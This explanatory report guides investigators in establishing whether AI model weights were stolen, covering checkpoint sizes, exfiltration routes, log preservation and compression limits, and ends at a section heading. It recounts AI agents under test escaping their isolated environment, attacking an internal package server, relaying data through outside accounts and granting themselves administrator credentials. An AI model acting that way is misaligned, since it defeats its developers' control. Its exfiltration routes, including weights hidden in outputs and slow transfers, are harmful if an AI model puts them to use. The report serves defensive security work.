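# Establishing whether an AI model checkpoint was stolen, and which one, after a suspected breach

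## What a checkpoint is and what investigators must establish

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model does its job well. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's state at one moment, saved as files on disk. Anyone with the right checkpoint and suitable computers can run the model without its developer knowing. So when an intruder gets into an AI developer's systems, investigators must establish whether the intruder took a checkpoint, which one, and how much of it. This work is a kind of digital forensics, the reconstruction of past events on computers from the traces they left. Investigators use storage logs, the state of individual machines, network records and cloud bills, often with some of those records missing.

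### Who wants the weights

The research organization RAND (2024) called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival without the weights would have to repeat that effort, while a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and the computing power to run it. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

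Computing power is a modest obstacle. The French company Mistral offers its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 processors.

Possible thieves range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. A criminal may want something to sell. A state or a competitor may want to use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring, or to learn how the developer built it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations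 behind them. The motive affects what the thief takes, since running a model requires much less data than resuming its training exactly where it stopped.

A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The developer therefore needs to know whether to act as though someone else has a working copy. The answer determines whom it must warn and whether safeguards that exist only on its own servers still protect anyone.

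### The files and the records about them

Developers split a large checkpoint into many files, called shards. For example, anyone can inspect the files of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The listing has 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes (TB). The weights are in 96 numbered shards, most of them about 17 gigabytes (GB) each. Nearly all the other files are tiny by comparison, and the configuration file is 7 kilobytes.

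The platform also publishes a hash for large files, such as the one Hugging Face lists for a 4.86 GB shard of an older model. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a completely different string. An investigator who finds a stray file can compare its hash with the developer's list to tell whether the file is an exact copy of a known shard.

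Checkpoints saved during training are larger than the weights alone because they also contain optimizer state, the numbers the training software uses to calculate how far to move each weight at the next step. If a training run crashes, engineers load the last full checkpoint and continue from there. Running the model doesn't require optimizer state. A single model usually has many checkpoints, including those from partway through training, the finished version, later versions with further tuning and perhaps a quantized one for serving customers.

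Companies commonly keep these files in an object store, a form of cloud storage that holds each file as a named object and returns it on request. If a company has turned on the right logging, every request for a shard adds a line to an audit trail, a log of who asked the system to do what, and when.

Egress is data that leaves a defined boundary, such as the company's network or its cloud account. The usual evidence for it is the flow record, a summary of one network conversation that gives the two endpoints, the times and the number of packets and bytes, but not the content. An investigator with only flow records can see that 5 GB went to an unfamiliar address on a Tuesday night, but needs other evidence to determine whether those 5 GB were a shard or a video archive.

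### How big a checkpoint is

The size of the weights follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Large models at "full precision" usually store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Strictly, this is half precision, since the older standard was 32 bits, but many developers release their uncompressed models in this format. Investigators can check the formula against the files of models that companies published in 2026.

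GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 TB (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), which is almost exactly 2 bytes per parameter. Ling-2.5-1T has a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format (SGLang, *Ling-2.5-1T*), and its files take up about 2 TB (*Ling-2.5-1T（1 万亿参数）*, a Chinese-language guide). Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.1 TB at 8 bits per parameter (Unsloth, *Mistral Large 4*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot stores at 4 bits each.

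| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size by the formula | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 2 | 1.51 TB | 1.51 TB |
| Ling-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | 2 | 2.0 TB | about 2 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 1 | 1.0 TB | 1.1 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |

The formula slightly underestimates file sizes for the two models that use fewer bits per parameter. Kimi K3's files work out at about 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 4. These formats store a shared scaling factor for each small block of weights, and developers often leave some layers at higher precision. Rounding in the advertised parameter count can add to the gap. An investigator at the affected company can read the true file sizes from the object store instead. The formula is useful for outsiders and for checking that a listed size makes sense.

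Size is poor evidence of identity, though. Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, yet its files are only about 3 percent larger. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, is also 1.51 TB, the same size as GLM-5 before it (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.1*). Successive versions of one model normally have the same shape and so the same size. If 1.5 TB left a company that held all of these models, investigators could not tell from the volume alone which one was taken.

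Investigators can also misjudge sizes by confusing units. Network engineers measure data in bits, so they would describe a 2.0 TB checkpoint as 16 terabits. Some storage tools use binary units and report the same files as 1.82 tebibytes. Someone who mistakes tebibytes for terabytes may conclude that 9 percent of the checkpoint is missing.

### An invented case

The rest of this report uses an invented case as its worked example. An AI developer has a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, so the weights take up 2.0 TB. The developer keeps them as 400 shards of 5 GB each. Ling-2.5-1T is a real model of about this size.

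The developer also holds a full training checkpoint of the same model, which is seven times larger:

| Contents of the training checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two running averages kept by the optimizer, at 32 bits each | 8 | 8 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

The training checkpoint includes 32-bit weights because the change from a single training step is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. It therefore contains two copies of the weights, one in each format. A thief with access to the 14 TB file set could take either copy and ignore most of the data.

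An intruder had access to the developer's systems for 60 days, but logs survive only for days 25 to 60.

### Four questions

People who ask whether a model was stolen are usually asking four questions: whether the intruder read the checkpoint, whether data left, which checkpoint it was, and whether the copy is complete enough to use. The answers come from different records, and an investigator can be sure of one but know almost nothing about another.

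Investigators mainly use storage logs to determine whether a checkpoint was read. Machines read checkpoints all day for legitimate reasons, such as loading the model's weights when a server starts up to answer customers. In the invented case, 400 reads in a row could be a theft or a routine restart. To tell which, investigators check which account made the requests, where they came from, and whether anyone had scheduled the job.

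Investigators can use network records and bills to establish whether data left. These show how much was transferred and where it went, but contain little information about its content. Identifying the checkpoint may require object names, hashes or examining a recovered copy. Investigators also need to establish whether the copy is complete, because 399 of the 400 shards would contain 99.75 percent of the bytes but lack 2.5 billion weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. This is a reasonable starting point, but the paper does not test it, and the value of a partial copy depends a good deal on which part is missing.

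"Accessed", "copied" and "exfiltrated" are different findings, but incident statements tend to blur them. An intruder has accessed a checkpoint if they opened or requested at least part of its contents, not if they only listed the file names. They have copied it if they made a second set of the bytes, even on another machine inside the same company. They have exfiltrated it if a copy reached a place the developer does not control. An intruder who copies a 2.0 TB checkpoint to an internal server, then loses access the next morning before moving it out, has caused a serious incident, but the model is still secret because the copy was not exfiltrated.

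The read, the copy and the exfiltration are not always separate steps. If the intruder has a valid key and requests the shards directly from a computer outside the company, all three are one event, and a single log may cover it. Data can also leave without a suspicious read anywhere. Brown and colleagues analyze an attacker who has already taken over a server that runs the model, where the weights sit unencrypted. The object store's audit trail would then contain only the server's own legitimate request, so a clean storage log does not rule out theft.

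### What the bulk of the weights is good for

Most stolen secrets are small. A password is a few dozen bytes. A list of 10 million customers, at 200 bytes each, is 2 GB, a thousandth the size of the checkpoint in the invented case, and even half the list is worth having. Some of an AI developer's other secrets can leave without crossing the network, so counting outgoing bytes cannot show that they stayed inside. RAND says that an engineer can carry a model's architecture in their head, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that research insights leak through conversations and visible screens.

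Sending 2.0 TB of weights over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours at full speed, and that much traffic should appear in flow records and probably on a bill. RAND's study uses the working assumption that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. Brown and colleagues likewise consider weights harder to move out than individual customer records. If all the unexplained data that left by every possible route adds up to less than the smallest useful copy, then no useful copy left. This total is an upper bound on the theft, and it holds even if investigators never learn what the intruder was doing.

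Both figures in the bound are uncertain. The smallest useful copy may be far below 2.0 TB, since Brown and colleagues shrank a small model sixteenfold with little loss of quality. The unexplained volume is hard to measure because AI developers send out a lot of data for legitimate reasons. Suppose a company legitimately sends out 500 TB a month and can account for that total only to within 1 percent. That 1 percent is 5 TB, enough to hide two copies of the checkpoint in the invented case.

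A thief can also make a transfer less noticeable by sending the data slowly. Spread evenly over 60 days, 2.0 TB is 33 GB a day, or about 3 megabits per second, which is less than the 5 megabits per second that Brown and colleagues allow for one high-definition video stream. That transfer would not stand out on a traffic graph, although its total would still count against the bound.

Above all, the inequality covers only the routes and days for which records exist. A person who walks out with a few storage drives creates no flow record. In the invented case, the network logs for days 1 to 24 are gone. On any of those days, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could have carried out the full 2.0 TB in 27 minutes.

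## Listing the time window, the copies and the ways out

An upper bound on how much data left is reliable only if it covers every route and day the intruder could have used. Investigators therefore begin by listing when the intruder could have acted, where the weights were at the time, and how data could have left those places. If they start with the logs instead, they will search the systems that keep good logs and may overlook the ones that keep none.

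General guidance on break-ins supports this order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guide to incident response, SP 800-61. In its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise organizations to estimate an incident's scope and keep refining the estimate. They give few working instructions because they think the details now change too often for a single static document. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives more concrete steps in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which it based on the previous revision. An AI developer has to add the steps specific to model weights.

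### The time window

The time window starts at the earliest moment the intruder could have got in, such as the day a password leaked or someone installed the vulnerable software. The first alert shows only when somebody noticed the intrusion. Investigators should choose a later start only if they have evidence that nobody got in before it.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how long before the alert the time window may need to start. AI agents that the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. This was not a theft of weights, but the public accounts of it are unusually detailed. The alert that started the response came on July 19. The technical report that OpenAI published in August traces related activity back to May 8, 72 days earlier. On that day an agent trying to reach the internet first attacked Artifactory, an internal server that supplies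 software packages. Agents had reached the internet by May 26.

An earlier alert came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff linked the scan to a security evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. Investigators should reread closed alerts, because the explanations accepted at the time may no longer hold.

Published dates for an incident can mean different things. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions that the company could recover, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research firms METR and Redwood Research looked only at July 7 to 13 because OpenAI had asked them to. Neither investigation covered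 the full period in which something could have been taken, or needed to. A theft investigation does need to cover that period, so its report should say whether its dates come from the evidence, the surviving records or the terms of the assignment.

Investigators also need evidence of when the window ended. It closes only when the company has cut off every account, key and foothold the intruder could use, and even then a copy staged on a forgotten internal server could leave later. On July 5 OpenAI took the compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. On July 19 other agents found key material that earlier activity had left in the server's cache, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

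CISA's playbook describes scoping as a repeated process, in which investigators use each finding to guide the next search. Finding an earlier login moves the start of the window earlier. A newly discovered account adds its own dates and permissions, and those permissions may reach copies that nobody had considered. Whenever the start moves, investigators have to recheck every log, because a log that covered the whole old window may cover only part of the new one.

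In the invented case, the first alert came on day 58. The earliest suspicious login in the surviving logs was on day 31, but those logs do not cover anything before day 25. The intruder had logged in with an access key that an employee had accidentally published in a code repository on day 1. The window therefore runs from day 1 to day 60, when the developer revoked the last of the intruder's credentials.

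### The copies

A model is rarely in only one place, though companies tend to think of it that way. RAND considered five environments in which developers need to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of other organizations that run the model themselves. The list can also be organized by the work that needs the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, includes training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings. Evaluation clusters belong on the list too.

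A checkpoint can exist in several copies. Storage systems keep backups, snapshots (frozen images of a disk) and replicas in a second data center. Servers keep local caches so that they can restart quickly. A partner's cloud may hold a copy for customers there, and the serving team may have made a quantized version.

Some copies exist only because nobody deleted them. RAND warns of training checkpoints left over from old runs and of researchers' "temporary" copies that became permanent. It cites a breach at Uber in which attackers exploited database backups kept in a less secure environment than the originals. OpenAI had trouble finding every copy even with the whole company mobilized. It reported that it had locked down the weights of the model family involved by July 23, then found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint on July 29.

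Investigators can start by asking each team about copies, but they should also search the storage itself. In the invented case, any large group of 5 GB files is a lead, and matching hashes would confirm an exact copy of the shards. A hash search won't find a quantized version because its files are different, so investigators also look for records of jobs that convert weights between formats.

The list has to include every copy that existed during the time window, even if it was later deleted. If a cleanup job deleted a copy on day 40, the intruder could have read it for more than five weeks before that, but a search of current storage won't find it. Job scheduler records of what ran on which machines can help identify these temporary copies.

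For each copy, investigators record which checkpoint it is, its format and size, who could read it, and which networks it could reach. The networks help them identify how the copy could have been taken out. A thief who takes a copy from a partner's cloud may never touch the developer's systems, in which case the developer's logs won't record the theft. The only plausible way to take a copy off an isolated network may be on a drive.

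### The ways out

Data can leave through the company's internet connection or through a service meant to bring data in. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and got out through the package server. They also used other people's accounts. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services. The agents used one as an outbound relay and staging path and another to store data. Most filters would treat traffic to a well-known service as normal.

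The amounts of data in that incident were small compared with model weights. One private file that an agent downloaded was 731 megabytes, about 0.04 percent of the 2.0 TB checkpoint in the invented case. The incident is good evidence that such routes exist, but not that they could carry a whole model. Investigators should still list these routes and work out their capacity afterwards.

Several routes stay inside the cloud provider's systems. An intruder with enough permissions can copy objects to another customer's account, change a replication rule (a standing instruction to keep a second copy of stored files somewhere else), or share a snapshot with an outside account, which then makes its own copy. In these three cases the provider moves the data across its own network, bypassing the company's internet gateway. The intruder can also create a signed download link, which lets anyone who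 has it fetch a file without logging in. RAND describes a 2023 accident in which a Microsoft access token gave far more access than intended and exposed 38 TB of confidential data, 19 times the size of the invented checkpoint.

Private interconnects, the dedicated lines between a company and its partners, often bypass the internet gateway too. So does the network of a hosting provider that owns the building and the cables.

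A more unusual way out is through ordinary model outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who controls a server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to users. A trusted server can replay the same prompts and expose the altered answers. However, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out that harmless numerical differences between machines also change some words, so investigators have to combine evidence from many responses. They can do this only if the company kept the prompts and responses.

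Finally, someone can physically carry the weights out. Stricter network security may make this more common. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues caps the outgoing bandwidth of the most protected areas and requires larger transfers to be made on encrypted physical media, so a company that follows it will regularly have drives full of weights in transit. Investigators should also list networks that are supposed to be isolated. One expert told RAND that isolated classified networks with automated testing had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

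For data theft, CISA's playbook suggests firewall, web proxy, domain-name, network, cloud and intrusion-detection logs. These are sensible for most routes but would miss a drive in a backpack, and CISA says its list is only a sample. A table with one row per route makes such omissions easier to notice:

| Route | Record that would show a transfer | Resolution | Who holds it | What decides when it expires |
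|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet egress | Flow records | One entry per conversation, sometimes only a sample | Company or cloud provider | Log settings |
| Copy to another cloud account | Object store's audit trail | One entry per request | Company, if it turned on logging of reads | Log settings |
| Replication rule | Log of administrative changes | One entry per change, no byte count | Company | Log settings |
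| Shared snapshot | Log of administrative changes | One entry per permission granted, no byte count | Company | Log settings |
| Signed download link | Object store's audit trail | One entry per request | Company, if it turned on logging of reads | Log settings |
| Private interconnect | Traffic counters at each end | Total bytes per interval | Company and partner | Separate settings at each end |
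| Hosting provider's network | Provider's traffic meters | Usually hourly or daily totals | Provider | Provider's policy or the contract |
| Model outputs | Stored prompts and responses | One entry per response | Team that serves the model | Log settings and privacy promises to customers |
| Physical media | Drive inventory, door records, machines' records of attached devices | One entry per drive, visit or connection, no byte count | Data center staff | Each holder's policy, or the next time someone wipes the machine |

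In a real investigation, the last column holds dates. Investigators should take them from the settings in force during the time window, because those settings may differ from the written policy and the intruder may have changed them.

The detail in a row's records limits what the row can prove. The administrative log can show that someone shared a snapshot at 3 a.m., but not whether the other account copied all of it. A daily traffic total can show that 2 TB crossed a link without showing whether it went in one transfer or ten thousand.

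### What to save first

Many logs delete themselves on a schedule, so the expiry dates set the order of work. Investigators also have to allow for the time it takes to get a copy:

slack = days until the oldest needed record expires − days needed to obtain a copy

Investigators should first collect the record with the least slack, which is the time left before it expires minus the time needed to obtain it. If a provider's record expires in 30 days and the provider takes three weeks to release it, the slack is 9 days. A log that expires in 10 days is slightly less urgent if the company can export it in an afternoon. Investigators rarely know how long outside holders will take to answer, so they should send those requests on the first day.

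On the first day, investigators also need to preserve data on the machines that the intruder used, because the contents of memory are lost when a machine restarts. TechTarget, summarizing CISA's advice, warns that repairing systems before protecting their data can destroy this evidence, and lists failure to preserve logs as a common mistake. In its response, OpenAI preserved the files held in an outside account that the agents had used for staging. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them, which helped the two companies establish that they were investigating the same incident.

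CISA also recommends keeping a detailed log of all evidence collected. For each export, investigators can note who made it and when, and store a hash of the file so they can later prove nobody has altered it.

The developer in the invented case has five routes to consider:

| Route | Record | Resolution | Holder | Kept for | Days covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet gateway | Flow records | One entry per conversation | Developer | 35 days | 25–60 |
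| Object store, including copies to other accounts and download links | Audit trail | One entry per request | Developer | 35 days | 25–60 |
| Private link to a partner's cloud | Traffic meter | Daily total | Partner | 13 months | 1–60 |
| Model outputs | Prompts and responses | One entry per response | Developer | 35 days | 25–60 |
| Removable drives | None | – | – | – | None |

Three of the four records are in one central archive that deletes everything after 35 days. When the alert came on day 58, the archive still went back to day 23. Nobody acted to preserve it until day 60, and by then the records from days 23 and 24 were gone. Switching off automatic deletion comes first because it preserves all three records at once. The partner's meter readings are less urgent, since the oldest will be kept for another 11 months, but the request for them should still go out the same day.

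If the developer could not switch off deletion, the order of the export would matter too. Suppose the team can export 12 days of logs per day, so exporting all 36 takes three days. If it starts with the newest logs, which look the most relevant, the archive will delete days 25 and 26 before the team gets to them. The team would lose no logs by starting with the oldest.

Five routes over 60 days make 300 combinations of route and day. The records cover 36 days on each of three routes and all 60 days on the partner link, for a total of 168 combinations, or 56 percent. This figure helps track progress, but it is not the chance of having caught a theft, because thieves do not choose routes and days at random.

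Investigators should keep the empty row for removable drives in the table and state as a limit of the finding that no record would show a copy carried out on a drive on any of the 60 days. They should also state why a cell is empty. A copy of an expired log may survive in a backup or with a provider. If nobody ever recorded the route, investigators need other evidence, such as a count of the drives or camera footage from the data center, and the footage may expire sooner than any of the logs.

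## How small a stolen copy could be

A thief can shrink a model's weights before sending them, so the model may have been stolen even if the total unexplained traffic is smaller than the file on the developer's disks. Suppose investigators in the invented case find at most 600 GB of unexplained traffic. The full 2.0 TB file cannot have left by the routes they checked, but a 4-bit copy, at about 500 GB, could have.

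Investigators should instead compare the total with the smallest useful copy, or minimum theft size:

minimum theft size in bytes = number of parameters × fewest usable bits per parameter ÷ 8

Investigators need a separate minimum-size estimate for each checkpoint the intruder could reach. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 250 GB and a 70-billion-parameter model only 17.5 GB. Unexplained outbound traffic totaling 100 GB would therefore rule out a 2-bit copy of the larger model but not of the smaller one. Overestimating the minimum size is more dangerous than underestimating it, because investigators may then rule out a theft that happened, whereas an underestimate only leaves the question open.

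### Savings that lose nothing

Taking only the 16-bit weights reduces the hypothetical training checkpoint from 14 TB to 2.0 TB. A thief who wants to resume training needs at least about 12 TB before any compression, because the 16-bit weights can be left out and recreated by rounding the 32-bit ones.

Lossless compression shrinks a file in a way that software can reverse exactly. Most large models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and 7 for the fraction (the exact value within that range). Trained weights can be compressed because they fall in a narrow range of sizes, so the same few exponents keep recurring. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) found only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents in use, and 12 of them covered almost 99.9 percent of the weights. Exponents make up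 half the file, and giving the common ones shorter codes cut that half to a third of its size and the whole file to two thirds.

Later work has confirmed this figure without improving on it much. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reduced Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB, a saving of 32 percent. Measurements in *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) help explain the limit. The exponent carries only 2.7 to 3.3 bits of information, but the sign and fraction use almost all of their 8 bits, so each weight needs 10.7 to 11.3 bits. Exploiting patterns among neighboring exponents saved at most another 0.43 bits per weight. In the invented case, an exact copy would therefore be about 1.3 to 1.4 TB. Investigators can also compress the developer's copy of the checkpoint and measure the result.

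A thief who already has a related model may need to take only the differences between the two. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed three variants of RoBERTa, an older language model, to 84 percent of their original size on average, and the differences between pairs of variants to 56 percent. Investigators should allow for this if the developer built its model on a public one, or if the thief may have taken an earlier checkpoint. The figures below are for a thief who has no related model.

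### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization saves more space, but it changes the weights. In the invented case, an 8-bit copy takes up 1.0 TB and a 4-bit copy 0.5 TB. As with Kimi K3, real files can be larger. The 4-bit release of Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters like the invented model, takes up about 595 GB (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*).

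Multiplying the lossless saving by the quantization saving would underestimate the size of a stolen copy. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that low-bit formats no longer have the 8-bit exponent that lossless methods shorten. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) reports that lossless compression shrank DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with 8-bit weights, by only 15 percent, from 623 GB to 530 GB. At that rate, the invented 8-bit copy would shrink to 0.85 TB, not the 0.67 TB that multiplying the savings would give. Hershcovitch and colleagues found savings of 9 to 15 percent on some quantized models and none on others.

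How small a quantized copy can be depends on how closely it must match the original. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses two standards. The looser one requires the copy's benchmark scores to stay within the original's run-to-run variation, which took as little as 3.3 bits per parameter for one model and 3.59 for Llama-3.3-70B. The stricter one requires the copy to give each possible next word nearly the same probability as the original does, which took 5 to 6 bits. At those rates, a trillion-parameter copy would take up about 0.4 TB under the looser standard and 0.6 to 0.75 TB under the stricter one.

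Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. They divide most of their weights among many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Until recently there was little evidence on how such models would behave at around 2 bits. In 2026, Lee and colleagues and Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, in *GSQ*, tested trillion-parameter Kimi models on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500):

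| Model | Bits per expert weight | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, original | 4.5 | 95.7 | 89.5 | 96.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5, version of Lee and colleagues | 2.75 | 84.7 | 76.5 | 96.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6, original | 4.5 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6, version of Dadgarnia and colleagues | 2.13 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 93.7 |

The smaller K2.6 copy lost less, perhaps partly because Lee and colleagues designed their format for speed. The underlying models also differ. Dadgarnia and colleagues did not retrain the Kimi models after compressing them, so a thief could run such a copy straight away. At 2.13 bits throughout, the invented model would take up 266 GB. A real copy would be somewhat larger, because Dadgarnia and colleagues left the parts of the model outside those experts at their original precision.

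Investigators who find a file labeled "2-bit" should check its actual size. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) found that "2-bit" versions of the small model Qwen3-1.7B held 2.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, because their makers had kept sensitive parts at higher precision. Sukthanker and Cameron compressed a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. The compressed model scored 94.8 on MATH-500, against 97.5 for the original.

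### Compression that needs retraining

Quality can fall steeply at around 2 bits. *GEMQ* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.7 billion parameters, on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25. The model scored 54.9 at full precision, 47.4 at 2.5 bits, 28.6 at 2 bits and 24.1 at 1.5 bits.

A thief can accept a badly damaged copy, though, if further training would repair it. Brown and colleagues tested this in January 2026. Ordinary quantization has to produce a model that runs efficiently in its compressed form. They dropped this requirement, compressed two small Qwen2 models much harder, rebuilt them at full size and then retrained them. The budget was 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 50 million tokens for the one with 7 billion. The last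 column below removes the 25 points that guessing would earn:

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 97% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 89% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 80% |
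| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 52% |

A small model with random weights scored 25.6 on MMLU after the same retraining. The retraining alone therefore taught it almost nothing that MMLU measures, so the knowledge in the other copies must have survived in the compressed weights. A trillion-parameter model would take up 144 GB at 1.15 bits per parameter and 73 GB at 0.58 bits. The paper calls the 1.15-bit result sixteenfold compression, but the reduction from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold.

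MMLU probably understates the damage. At 1.15 bits the small model lost only 1.6 points, but when predicting ordinary web text it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. Sukthanker and Cameron found a similar pattern when they left out parts of their method. The average on seven standard tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, while the MATH-500 score fell from 43 to between 28 and 37. A copy that still answers knowledge questions may have lost much of the reasoning that made the model worth stealing.

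### From small models to frontier models

The two Qwen2 results don't show the effect of model size, because the larger model had about 90 times less retraining per parameter. It is just as unclear how much retraining would be needed to repair a frontier model. If the retraining has to grow with the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 670 billion tokens to match what the 1.5-billion-parameter model got. If it has to grow with the original training data, a model trained on 14 trillion tokens would need 2 billion. A small company could afford to retrain on 2 billion tokens, but 670 billion would be a serious training run.

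Some evidence suggests that large models compress better. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantization does less harm to larger models but more harm to models trained on more data, and *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion. Qwen2-1.5B had about 4,700 training tokens per parameter. A trillion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens would have 14, so by this reasoning it should be easier to shrink. Results from Dadgarnia and colleagues fit this. At 2.13 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 5.2 points across five tests and Llama-3.1-70B lost 3.4.

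*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) disputes the explanation based on training data. It follows models of up to 32 billion parameters through training and finds that the harm from quantization jumps near the end, when developers reduce the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). If this holds for frontier models, a thief may be able to shrink a checkpoint from the middle of training further than the finished model and still have a usable copy, even though the two original files are the same size.

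Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter. At that rate the invented model would fit in 12.5 GB, about as much as a few films. They based this on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not test whether the compressed model worked. There is good reason to doubt that it would. If weights behaved like independent draws from a bell curve, information theory implies that storing them at 0.1 bits each would leave an average squared error of at least 87 percent of their variance. Compression can do better on real weights because they have some structure. But squared error is also lower when the weights themselves are smaller, even if compression destroys just as much of what they encode.

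There is little other evidence on compressing current frontier models below 2 bits per parameter. *ProQuant* (2026), a paper on very low-bit mixture-of-experts models, tested no model above 35 billion parameters. Dadgarnia and colleagues credit an earlier method, QMoE, with compressing a trillion-parameter model to below 1 bit per parameter. That model was Google's Switch Transformer from 2021, which was trained on far less text than current models. Developers can do little to raise the minimum size. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, its compressed size grew by only 3 to 10 percent.

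### Choosing a threshold

The smaller sizes apply only if the intruder could compress the weights before copying them out, or found a copy that was already small. Compressing a trillion parameters takes computing power, disk space and time inside the developer's environment. An intruder with just a signed download link could fetch files only as the developer stored them. In the invented case, the smallest copy they could take is the full 2.0 TB, unless the link also gave access to a quantized copy. If the intruder could run programs on a server with access to the weights, investigators should assume that compression was possible until that server's records show otherwise.

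For intruders who could compress, three thresholds cover most of the claims a developer may want to make:

| Threshold | Bits per parameter | Size in the invented case | What the thief would have | Claim that a smaller unexplained total supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.7 | 1.3 TB | The exact weights | No exact copy left |
| Cheaply usable | 2 | 250 GB | A model that runs at once, with some loss on hard problems | No copy left that works without retraining |
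| Usable after costly repair | 0.58 | 73 GB | A damaged model that needs retraining | No copy left at any size that tests have shown to be repairable |

Each claim covers only the routes and days with records. To tell the public that no usable copy left, a developer should use the 73 GB threshold and add that it rests on a test of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 250 GB threshold suits more urgent decisions, such as whether to act as though someone could already be running the model without its safeguards. A total below the 1.3 TB threshold does not rule out misuse, since a 4-bit copy is less than half that size. If the unexplained total in the invented case were 600 GB, the developer could claim only that no exact copy had left.

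## Reconstructing who read the checkpoint from storage logs

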